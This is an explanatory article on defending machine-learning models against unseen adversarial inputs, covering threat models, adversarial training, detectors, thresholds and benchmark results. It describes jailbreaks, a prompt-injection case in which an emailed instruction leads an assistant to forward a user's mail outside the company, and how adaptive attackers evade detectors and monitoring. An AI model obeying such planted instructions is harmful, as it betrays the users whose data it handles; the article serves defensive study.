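# Defences against adversarial inputs that a deployed model has never seen: adversarial training, pattern detection and low-confidence alerts

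## What a new adversarial pattern is and where the defences act

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Some attackers tamper with the training data, and some try to copy the model or extract confidential information from it. Others leave the trained model unchanged and send it an *adversarial input*, which is designed to make the model give a wrong or forbidden output. Much of the literature calls this an "adversarial example".

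Adversarial inputs are older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of research, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) trace them to the mid-2000s, when researchers showed that slight changes to a spam message could get it past filters. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues showed that neural networks had the same weakness, and that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could change the model's answer. With large language models, attackers have moved from altering pixels to altering the wording of prompts.

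The three main defences are to train the model on attacks labelled with the correct answers (*adversarial training*), to look for suspicious inputs or series of inputs, and to have the system withhold its decision when its confidence is low (*abstention*). None of these rests on the kind of proof that supports modern cryptography. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that no such proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use, so developers mostly adopt a defence because it appears to work. That evidence comes only from attacks that somebody has tried, and whether the defence works on a new one depends a good deal on what "new" means.

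### Threat models and perturbation sets

Calling a model robust means little without a *threat model*, which states what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows about the system and how many queries the attacker can send. The *perturbation set* is all the altered versions of an input that the threat model allows.

For images the set often has a short formula. Let $x$ be an image, $x_i$ the value of pixel $i$, and $\varepsilon$ the largest permitted change to any pixel. Then

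$$S(x) = \{\,x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\,\}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, no pixel moves by more than about 3% of the range. If $f$ is the classifier and $y$ the right label, the attacker looks for some $x'$ in $S(x)$ with $f(x') \neq y$. *Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. The attack has to be stated because a weak search can miss an $x'$ that exists, and the figure then comes out too high. (Adversarial training uses the same set, in a min-max formula that minimises the model's error on the worst $x'$ the training procedure can find.)

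The standard image example is a stop sign that a car's vision system classifies as a speed-limit sign. In one demonstration that Vassilev and colleagues cite, black and white stickers defeated a road-sign classifier. The stickers lie outside $S(x)$ as defined above because they change a few pixels by a large amount. A model could therefore be perfectly robust on $S(x)$ and still misclassify the sign.

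Malware gives the attacker less freedom than images do. To make a detector label a malicious program harmless, the attacker must change the program without stopping it from running or doing its damage. Making small, arbitrary changes to its bytes, as one can to an image's pixels, usually breaks the file. The perturbation set here is every working program with the same malicious behaviour, which is enormous and has no simple formula. Vassilev and colleagues report that image attacks tend to produce infeasible inputs when researchers apply them to network traffic and similar security data. Pierazzi and colleagues nevertheless built working adversarial versions of Android malware.

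An attacker has even more freedom with a language model, because the perturbation set is more or less any text that still serves the attacker's purpose, and no $\varepsilon$ bounds it. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets the model to give help it was trained to refuse. *Prompt injection* hides instructions in material the model reads, to divert it from its user's task. For example, an assistant with access to someone's mailbox might open a new message to summarise it, and follow instructions in the message to forward other mail to an outside address. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to data and instructions reaching the model through a single channel.

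### Three senses of "new"

Suppose a defender has trained an image classifier on thousands of images altered within $S(x)$. An attacker then alters a new photograph with a new noise pattern, found by the same kind of search and within the same $\varepsilon$. This is a new instance of a known attack family. The defender can estimate how well the classifier will handle it by keeping some known attacks out of the training data and testing on those. Like ordinary machine learning, this estimate assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones.

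That assumption fails for an *unseen attack*, meaning an attack of a kind that the defender did not use in building the defence. The test on held-back examples then doesn't measure how well the defence handles the new attack. The defence will work only if the new family happens to share some property with the old ones, and the defender has no sample to check this with. In face recognition, for example, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, according to Vassilev and colleagues. These attempts used masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. In 2022 US prosecutors described a man who had used various wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A defence built on $S(x)$ has no particular reason to cover wigs, because they are not faint noise. OWASP's *Input threats*,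 a chapter of the AI Exchange (security guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation), likewise warns that in adversarial training the developer chooses the attack methods in advance, and the result may not generalise well to others.

An *adaptive attacker* knows or learns how the defence works and designs the attack against it. This is worse for the defender than a merely unfamiliar attack, because the attacker can discard every candidate that a fixed rule catches and send one that it misses. Average performance against past attacks, even across many attack families, is a poor guide to how the defence will do against such an attacker, who looks for the worst case.

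Vassilev and colleagues recount how Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and how Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences. Both results are years old and don't show how a system built in 2026 would perform. But the 2025 taxonomy still describes new defences as often looking very powerful and then failing quickly against unforeseen types of attack. It attributes this partly to poor evaluation, since attacking one's own defence in earnest is difficult and slow, and many researchers do it badly.

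The order of difficulty reflects how much the defender can find out beforehand, so individual attacks may not follow it. A detector may catch a crude attack of an unseen kind but miss a carefully made new instance of a known one.

### What the attacker knows, and whether the attacker adapts

An attacker with full, or "white-box", access has the model's architecture and parameters, and can compute directly which small change to an input moves the output most. An attacker with query-only, or "black-box", access can only send inputs and look at the answers. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker learns after each query whether the last change helped. The search is slower if the system returns only a label. Many real cases fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

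Restricting attackers to queries offers limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-only attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. OWASP gives thousands as typical for an attacker with no knowledge of the model, and roughly a tenth of that for one with full knowledge. The two estimates need not conflict, since the number depends on the model, the permitted changes and the detail in the answers, but a defender who counts on thousands is being optimistic. A transfer attack can require no queries to the target beforehand, because the attacker develops the input unobserved on a similar model and then sends it to the target.

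An attacker's level of access does not determine whether they adapt to the defence. A *static attacker* runs a fixed attack, or a stock list of prompts, whatever the defence. Someone who has the full weights but runs a standard attack and ignores the detector is static, whereas someone with only a chat window can adapt by noticing which wordings are refused and rewriting them. Evidence that testers had full access to a model therefore does not show that they targeted its defence.

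### Detection rates and thresholds

Most detectors produce a score, and the system raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. Two rates describe the result:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{attacks flagged}}{\text{all attacks}}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless inputs flagged}}{\text{all harmless inputs}}$$

Lowering the detection threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. Suppose that scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that harmless inputs average 0 while attacks from a known family average 2. Suppose also that attacks from a new family look more like ordinary traffic and average 1.

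| Threshold | Harmless inputs flagged | Known attacks flagged | New attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 2.3% |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts false alarms to about a seventh, but half of the known attacks now get through instead of a sixth. The new family does much worse damage without changing the false positive rate, so an operator who watches only false alarms would not notice it.

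OWASP advises running the detector on normal use and setting the threshold where the false positive rate is still acceptable. This requires no examples of attacks, so a defender can do it before the first one arrives. However, it fixes only the false positive rate in the table. If an adaptive attacker lowers the average attack score to 0, with the same spread, the detector flags attacks exactly as often as it flags harmless inputs.

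Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. The area under it equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. In the example, that area is about 0.92 for the known family and 0.76 for the new one. Because the area covers all thresholds, it can hide poor performance at the single, usually strict, threshold an operator uses. Vassilev and colleagues note that security applications need very low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms, even for previously unseen attacks. These two rates alone don't determine the *precision*, the share of flagged inputs that are real attacks, because precision also depends on how rare attacks are.

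### One input through a deployed system

In the earlier example, the email with the hidden instruction is on its way to the company's assistant. A defence might stop it at any of six places.

The developer has already changed one of them, the model's weights. If adversarial training covered this sort of message, the assistant summarises the email and ignores the instruction. This produces no alert, so nobody learns that an attack took place.

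Other defences sit in front of the model. An *anomaly detector* flags inputs unlike those in its record of normal traffic, and a *guard classifier* is a separate model that screens for attacks. The anomaly detector will also flag an *out-of-distribution input*, one from a different source than the training data, such as an honest enquiry in a language the firm rarely sees. OWASP considers anomaly detection often ineffective against inputs designed to mislead a classifier, because attackers keep them close to normal input. For images, another defence is to distort the input slightly and run the model on both versions. If the two answers differ strongly, the input's effect probably depended on some finely adjusted detail.

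An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it produces while processing the email. Because the probe reads these numbers rather than the text itself, a rewording that gets past a text filter will not necessarily get past the probe. But OWASP warns that an attacker may be able to craft one input that defeats both the model and a detector attached to it.

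Defences can also act on the model's output. Suppose the assistant now proposes to forward twelve messages to an unknown address. A guard classifier can examine the proposed action, or a plain rule can forbid sending mail outside the company. The rule has an advantage against new attacks because it needs to detect only the harm, not the attack. Vassilev and colleagues likewise recommend that designers assume a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output. They are more cautious about screening with a second language model, because attackers can target it too and it may fail on the same inputs as the first.

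The system can also use its *confidence score*, a number that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. When the score falls below a threshold, the system abstains and passes the case to a person. A commercial detector of phishing web pages worked this way. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose study Vassilev and colleagues summarise, examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial inputs, about 2%. The attackers had used only simple techniques like cropping, masking and blurring. Low-confidence alerts can therefore help analysts find real attacks, but analysts must also review many other inputs. The sample excluded any attacks that the detector had passed with high confidence.

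The last place a defence can act is the log of earlier queries. *Stateful detection* compares each query with previous ones instead of judging it alone. Forty near-copies of an odd email from the same sender in a week look like somebody searching for a version that works, even though a single copy may mean nothing. According to OWASP, such a search typically appears in a classifier's log as a series of small variations, often with rising confidence. This trace disappears if the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts or searches on another model.

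### How guidance and law name these controls

The two main guidance documents cover roughly the same ground under different names.

| Where the defence acts | Name in OWASP | Name in Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model's weights | Train adversarial; evasion robust model | Adversarial training; interventions during pre-training and post-training |
| Before the model | Anomalous input handling; evasion input handling; input distortion | Detecting and terminating harmful interactions; input modification |
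| Activations | Part of anomalous input handling and evasion input handling | Interpretability-based detection |
| Output | Sensitive output handling; prompt injection I/O handling | Detecting and terminating harmful interactions |
| Confidence | Thresholds come under anomalous input handling; obscure confidence | Usage restrictions, for limits on what the system returns |
| Log of queries | Unwanted input series handling; monitor use; rate limit | Monitoring and response; usage restrictions |

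"Obscure confidence" means rounding the confidence score or hiding it from users. A defender can use the score to decide when the model should abstain, but an attacker can use it to guide the search for an adversarial input, so a system may do best to use it internally and show little of it. NIST published the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which is voluntary to follow, as AI 100-2 E2025 in March 2025 and posted a corrected file on 1 April.

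Article 15 of the EU AI Act will legally require high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their life. Paragraph 5, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, names adversarial examples and calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks. It does not prescribe a technique or set a detection rate.

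None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. These systems, listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the Act sets the date at 2 August 2028.

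## How adversarial training works

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Researchers had already tried this with simple attacks when *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set out the formula that most later versions use.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the model's average error on the training data as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues replaced each training input with the worst altered version that the threat model allows:

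$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label $y$. $S(x)$ is the perturbation set defined earlier, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data.

The inner problem, the "max", is to find the altered input in $S(x)$ with the highest loss while the weights are held fixed, which is what an attacker would do. The outer problem, the "min", is to adjust the weights to reduce that loss.

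The objective covers the whole perturbation set $S(x)$ instead of a list of known attacks. If the highest loss in $S(x)$ is close to zero, no input in $S(x)$ fools the model, whatever search algorithm the attacker uses. This guarantee applies only to inputs in $S(x)$, and it requires knowing the true maximum loss. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large neural network in reasonable time, so in practice the developer trains on the worst input that a search finds.

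### A linear example

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact answer. The classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and classifies the input by the sign of the score. Suppose it has 1,000 features and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An input whose correct label is positive gets a score of +0.6, and the attacker may change each feature by at most 0.1.

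The attacker's best move is to shift every feature by the full 0.1, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.001, but there are a thousand of them:

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = 0.1 \times 1000 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

The score falls from +0.6 to −0.4 and the decision flips. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.03. A change too faint to notice can be so damaging because the tiny shifts in every feature all push the score in the same direction.

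Now train on that worst case. Let $s_i$ be the value of feature $i$ multiplied by the sign of its weight, so that a positive $s_i$ counts towards the right answer. The score after the attack is

$$\sum_i |w_i|\,(s_i - 0.1)$$

A larger weight on feature $i$ raises this score only if $s_i$ is above 0.1. Below 0.1, the attacker can reverse the feature's evidence, and training shrinks the weight towards zero. Suppose 950 of the features are weak, with $s_i = 0.04$, and 50 are strong, with $s_i = 0.44$. With every weight at 0.01, they give the original score of +0.6. Training removes the weak features. It would also raise the weights on the strong ones, but the table leaves those at 0.01 for simplicity.

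| | Before | After training on the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the clean input | +0.60 | +0.22 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 10 | 0.5 |
| Largest change the attacker can cause | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Score after the attack | −0.40 | +0.17 |

The sum of absolute weights has to shrink faster than the score does. Halving every weight would give a score of +0.3 and a worst change of 0.5, so the attack would still succeed.

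The example also suggests why robust models lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. The 950 weak features were real evidence and supplied almost two thirds of the original score, so the classifier would do better to use them on inputs that nobody has attacked.

### Projected gradient descent and the training loop

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss once to find whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. It then moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. This is the exact solution for a linear model but only a rough approximation for a deep network, where the direction that raises the loss changes as the input moves.

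Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi_{S(x)}$ moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a pixel's original value is 100 and $\varepsilon = 8$, its permitted range is 92 to 108. PGD might start the pixel at a random value of 105 and use steps of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108.

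Mądry and colleagues used these values of $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$, with seven steps, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks. One pass of the training loop goes like this:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and give each image a random starting change within $S(x)$.
3. Run the seven PGD steps on each image.
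4. Feed the altered images to the network, compare its answers with the original, correct labels, and update the weights once to reduce the loss.
5. Throw the altered images away and go on to the next batch.

The developer builds new altered images throughout training because those built against earlier weights are no use once the weights change. Some developers save effort by starting each search from the change they found for the same image on the previous pass through the data. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists this method among many variants.

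Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets close to the true maximum loss by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but the losses there were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is decent evidence about gradient searches, but, as they acknowledged, it can't rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss. There is also no full proof that the outer step, which updates the weights on the worst input, reduces the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem guarantees this if the network is smooth and the maximum is exact, but neither condition holds here. In the experiments, the loss still fell steadily.

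With ordinary training, a network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. With adversarial training, the same network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack with full access to its weights. Attack images developed on a separately trained copy were less effective, leaving accuracy at 64.2%. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, the corresponding model kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack tested.

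### Overfitting to the training attack

If the inner search is too weak, the network can learn to beat the search without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues saw this when they trained on FGSM with a large $\varepsilon$. FGSM produces a narrow range of altered images, so the network learned to handle those images but had no resistance to PGD.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports the same failure on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on FGSM kept 61.58% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, when $\varepsilon$ was 4, but 0.00% when it was 8. Clean accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8$ was still 84.89%, so ordinary tests alone would not have revealed the problem. Starting FGSM from a random point raised accuracy against AutoAttack to 35.77%, and the paper's proposed method raised it to 42.43%.

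That proposed method scored 51.31% against a 50-step PGD attack, nine points more than against AutoAttack. Even a test that looks careful can overstate a model's robustness if it resembles the attack used in training. All of these tests stay within $S(x)$. The next section covers attacks outside it, which are a harder problem.

### Computation and current scores

PGD training takes a lot of computation because it runs a full attack before every update of the weights. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust models also need more capacity and more data. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.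 Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic images, which took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

In April 2026, that model still ranked first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on published defences. The figures below all use an $\varepsilon$ of 8. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with a hundred classes.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
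|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, best listed model | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by nearly 30 points since 2017, but the best model still fails on more than a quarter of the images, even though the threat model has been known for years. Even these figures may be too high. One model in the list initially scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%. A stronger attack also lowered another model's score from 71.28% to 64.20%.

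To estimate whether more computation would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on synthetic data of varying amounts and quality, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy. Reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available when they wrote. They also ran a small study in which people classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer looked like the objects named in their labels. If a larger study confirms this, 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, and 73.71% should be compared with the human score of about 90%.

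Making a model bigger without adversarial training seems to help a little, depending on the attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, across very different kinds of image models, average attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. But most of the attacks in that average are things like random noise, geometric masks and ordinary image corruption, which don't search for the worst-case input. The table shows the effect of such a search on an undefended CIFAR-10 model.

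### Lost accuracy on clean inputs

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but not what the same network would have achieved with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. The robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points lower than that of the best ordinary model for the same task, depending on the dataset and the permitted changes. This comparison is a bit unfair because the best ordinary models often use newer and larger architectures. Where Bunzel found a published result for exactly the same architecture, the average loss was 4.0 to 14.0 points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it was 8.5 points, even though $\varepsilon$ there is only 4.

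The loss of accuracy on clean images can be reduced, however. The leading CIFAR-10 model is only about one percentage point less accurate on them than RobustBench's undefended model. But it is also a far bigger network trained on 300 million extra images, so its developers in effect used more computation to recover the accuracy. Nobody has managed this yet on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Bunzel reports that the ten most robust models there are on average 21 points less accurate than the best ordinary one.

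A developer can also choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, write the common versions of adversarial training as one loss with a weight $\beta$. In its simplest form it amounts to

$$(1-\beta)\,L(\theta, x, y) + \beta\,L(\theta, x', y)$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training, $\beta = 1$ gives the method of Mądry and colleagues, and $\beta = \tfrac12$ weights clean and attacked images equally. TRADES, a popular variant, replaces the difference between the two losses with a penalty for giving different answers to $x$ and $x'$. None of these settings removes the conflict. Wang and colleagues instead train separate copies of the network for clean and attacked images and repeatedly average their weights. They report that this gives a better balance than earlier methods.

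### Language models that read attacked text

The inner problem is harder to solve for text. An attacker can raise a pixel's value from 100 to 102, but can't change the word "invoice" by a similarly small amount. The search has to try substitutions and additions one by one, and it has no equivalent of the projection step to keep the result within a known distance of the original.

The simplest version for language models therefore keeps the same training loop but uses a different attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam. They then attacked the classifiers with an automated search for short strings that change the classifier's answer when added to the text. In each round, they generated new attacked examples and trained the model on a mixture of these and clean examples,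 all with the correct labels.

In one study, larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness but more computation, because each example took more to process. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed that study's public data for eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, under a preregistered plan. The computation needed to reduce the attack success rate on a spam task to 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much computation for adversarial training. Its original training takes ten times as much, so adversarial training falls from about 0.3% of the original computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

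This is only partly encouraging for defenders. Canale's result comes from one narrow task, and the test attack was a stronger run of the same search the models had trained on. It also holds the attacker's effort constant. When Howe and colleagues let both sides double their computation, the attack success rate rose at every model size they studied. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew and might eventually reverse, but that possibility is extrapolated from classifiers far smaller than today's leading systems.

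### Refusal training against an automated attacker

For a chat assistant, the wrong answer is usually compliance with a harmful request, so the correct "label" is a refusal. The developer starts with a list of requests the assistant should refuse and an automated attacker, often another language model. The attacker rewrites each request until the current version of the assistant complies, and a third model or a person checks that the reply is harmful. The developer then trains the assistant to answer each successful jailbreak with a suitable refusal. The attacker starts again on the updated assistant.

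This changes the assistant's weights so that it is more likely to refuse prompts like those the attacker found. If the training data contained only such prompts paired with refusals, the assistant could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the developer also includes harmless requests paired with helpful answers. These serve the same purpose as the clean images in the formula above.

The correct response to prompt injection is different. If a web page contains an instruction to forward somebody's mail, an assistant that refuses to read the page lets the attacker interrupt its work. The developer therefore trains the assistant to finish the user's task and ignore the planted instruction.

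The weakness in adversarial training for language models is the automated attacker. With images, PGD searches the whole of a well-defined set, but an automated attacker for text explores only the kinds of prompts it tends to generate. If it keeps reusing a few successful themes, the assistant may learn to recognise those themes and little else, much as an image network can overfit to FGSM.

Several AI companies have described loops of this kind. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that it had fine-tuned Gemini on prompt injections from its automated red-teaming system. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it exposes Claude during training to injections in simulated web pages and rewards it for not following them. The next month OpenAI described an attacker model, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for injections against the browsing agent in ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI said it trains the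 agent on the injections this model finds. These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't repeat the training because the weights are private.

### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Another approach avoids searching through text. A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called its embedding. These numbers can change by small amounts, so gradients, step sizes and projections work again. The developer computes the change to the embeddings, within some limit $\varepsilon$, that most increases the loss, and trains the model to give the right answer despite it. Zhao and colleagues cite this as a way to make BERT, an early language model from Google, more robust.

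*Latent adversarial training*, which Casper and colleagues (2024) proposed as a defence against failures that the developer has not foreseen, makes the change deeper inside the model. Let $h$ be the early layers, which turn the input into activations, and $g$ the later layers, which turn the activations into an answer:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

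The training loop takes ordinary inputs with their correct answers and runs the model's early layers as usual. It then searches for the addition $\delta$ to the activations that most increases the model's error, and updates the weights so that the model still answers correctly with $\delta$ added. Nobody has to write a prompt that would produce those activations. If a model represents "this request is harmless" in roughly the same way whichever prompt causes it, then training the model to resist shifts in that direction could protect against many jailbreaks at once, including ones nobody has written yet.

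Most of the argument depends on that "if". Some of the changed activations will correspond to no possible text, and defending against them lowers the model's accuracy without any benefit. Some real prompts will move the activations further than $\varepsilon$, or in a direction the search did not try. The developer also has to choose $\varepsilon$ by trial and error. With an image, one can see whether a change is visible, but there is no similar way to judge a distance between activations.

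## Whether trained robustness extends to attacks left out of training

An unseen attack usually lies outside the perturbation set the developer trained on, but some robustness may still carry over. How much does so has to be measured by experiment, though the linear classifier from the last section shows how robustness can fail to carry over.

### Two linear classifiers with opposite weaknesses

The original classifier in that example had 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. A second classifier, for comparison, uses only one feature and gives it a weight of 0.5. If both give an input a score of +0.6, an attacker must lower that score by more than 0.6 to flip the decision.

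In the last section the attacker could change every feature by up to 0.1. Call this the per-feature attack. In a total-budget attack, the attacker may change any feature by any amount as long as the changes add up to no more than 2. The best move is then to spend the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. The greatest damage from each attack is

$$\text{per-feature: } 0.1 \sum_i |w_i|, \qquad \text{total-budget: } 2 \max_i |w_i|$$

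| | 1,000 weights of 0.01 | One weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from the per-feature attack | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Score afterwards | −0.40 | +0.55 |
| Damage from the total-budget attack | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Score afterwards | +0.58 | −0.40 |

Each classifier resists one attack and fails against the other. A developer who tested only the per-feature attack would call the single-weight classifier robust, but changing one feature is enough to defeat it. The stickers on the road sign are a similar attack, since they change only part of the image.

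A classifier can resist both attacks. Training in the last section left the classifier with 50 strong features weighted at 0.01 and a score of +0.22. The per-feature attack lowers that score by 0.05 and the total-budget attack lowers it by 0.02, so the score stays positive under either attack.

But suppose training had put a weight of 0.5 on just one of those strong features. The clean score would again be 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.22, and the per-feature attack would again reduce it to 0.17. The min-max objective has the same value for both classifiers on this input, so it does not favour either, even though the total-budget attack does fifty times more damage to one than to the other.

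Researchers name these limits after mathematical norms. An $L_\infty$ limit caps the largest change to any one feature, as in $S(x)$. An $L_1$ limit caps the sum of the changes, and an $L_2$ limit caps the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. An $L_2$ attacker with a budget of 1 can lower the fifty-weight classifier's score by 0.07 and the single-weight classifier's score by 0.5. Training against $L_2$ would therefore favour the fifty-weight classifier, which happens to resist all three attacks.

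### Testing on eight withheld attacks

Deep networks are not linear, so researchers have to measure how much robustness carries over to attacks left out of training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) provides a benchmark, ImageNet-UA. The figures below come from the paper's 2023 version.

The benchmark has nineteen image attacks, eighteen of them new, and none of them simply limits how far the pixels may move. Eight form the core test. One adds snowflakes to the picture, one warps it, one covers it with coloured polygons, and one lays a pattern like wood grain over it. Each attack $A$ has adjustable settings $\delta$, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and PGD searches for the settings that do the most damage. The perturbation set is

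$$S_A(x) = \{\,A(x,\delta) : \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon_A\,\}$$

The limit $\varepsilon_A$ applies to the settings, so the pixels can change a great deal. The attacker has full access to the model, and the defender is not allowed to train on any of the eight attacks. The score, UA2 ("unforeseen adversarial accuracy"), is the model's average accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength.

A low score would mean little if the attacks made the images unrecognisable. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore asked people to label a sample, and they labelled 95.4% of the clean images and 91.2% of the attacked ones correctly. The models did much worse. In the table, the $L_\infty$ attack has an $\varepsilon$ of 4.

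| Model | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under $L_\infty$ attack | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | $L_\infty$ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | $L_2$ | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base | $L_\infty$ | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

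Some robustness carries over to unseen attacks. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older standard network, on these attacks from 1.6% to 10.0% in one trained version and 13.9% in another, but reduced accuracy on clean images by at least 20 percentage points. ConvNeXt-base, a newer design, kept 58.0% accuracy against the kind of attack it had trained on but only 22.3% against unseen ones, so the first figure greatly overstates how well it copes with a new attack.

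Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $L_2$ training as the stronger baseline, but for ResNet-50 its whole advantage over $L_\infty$ training comes from one attack, which alters the image in the compressed JPEG format. Against that attack, the $L_2$ model kept 39.7% accuracy and the $L_\infty$ model 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they averaged 10.2% and 10.4% respectively. Both scored below 1% on the attack that uses coloured polygons.

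The average also overstates a model's robustness if the attacker can choose which attack to use. ConvNeXt-base kept 47.9% accuracy against the wood-grain attack but only 2.5% against the polygons. The 2.5% figure is more relevant for an adaptive attacker, who would use the polygons.

DINOv2, a large model pretrained without labels, has the highest score in the table (27.7%) without any adversarial training. This may be partly because the attacks searched poorly for inputs that fool it. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced PGD with a stronger $L_\infty$ attack, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0.0%, whereas the $L_\infty$-trained ResNet-50 lost only about five points. The eight core attacks also rely on PGD, so a better search might lower DINOv2's score on them too. ConvNeXt-V2-large shows more generally that newer designs and more pretraining can help against the core attacks while leaving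 a model defenceless against $L_\infty$ noise.

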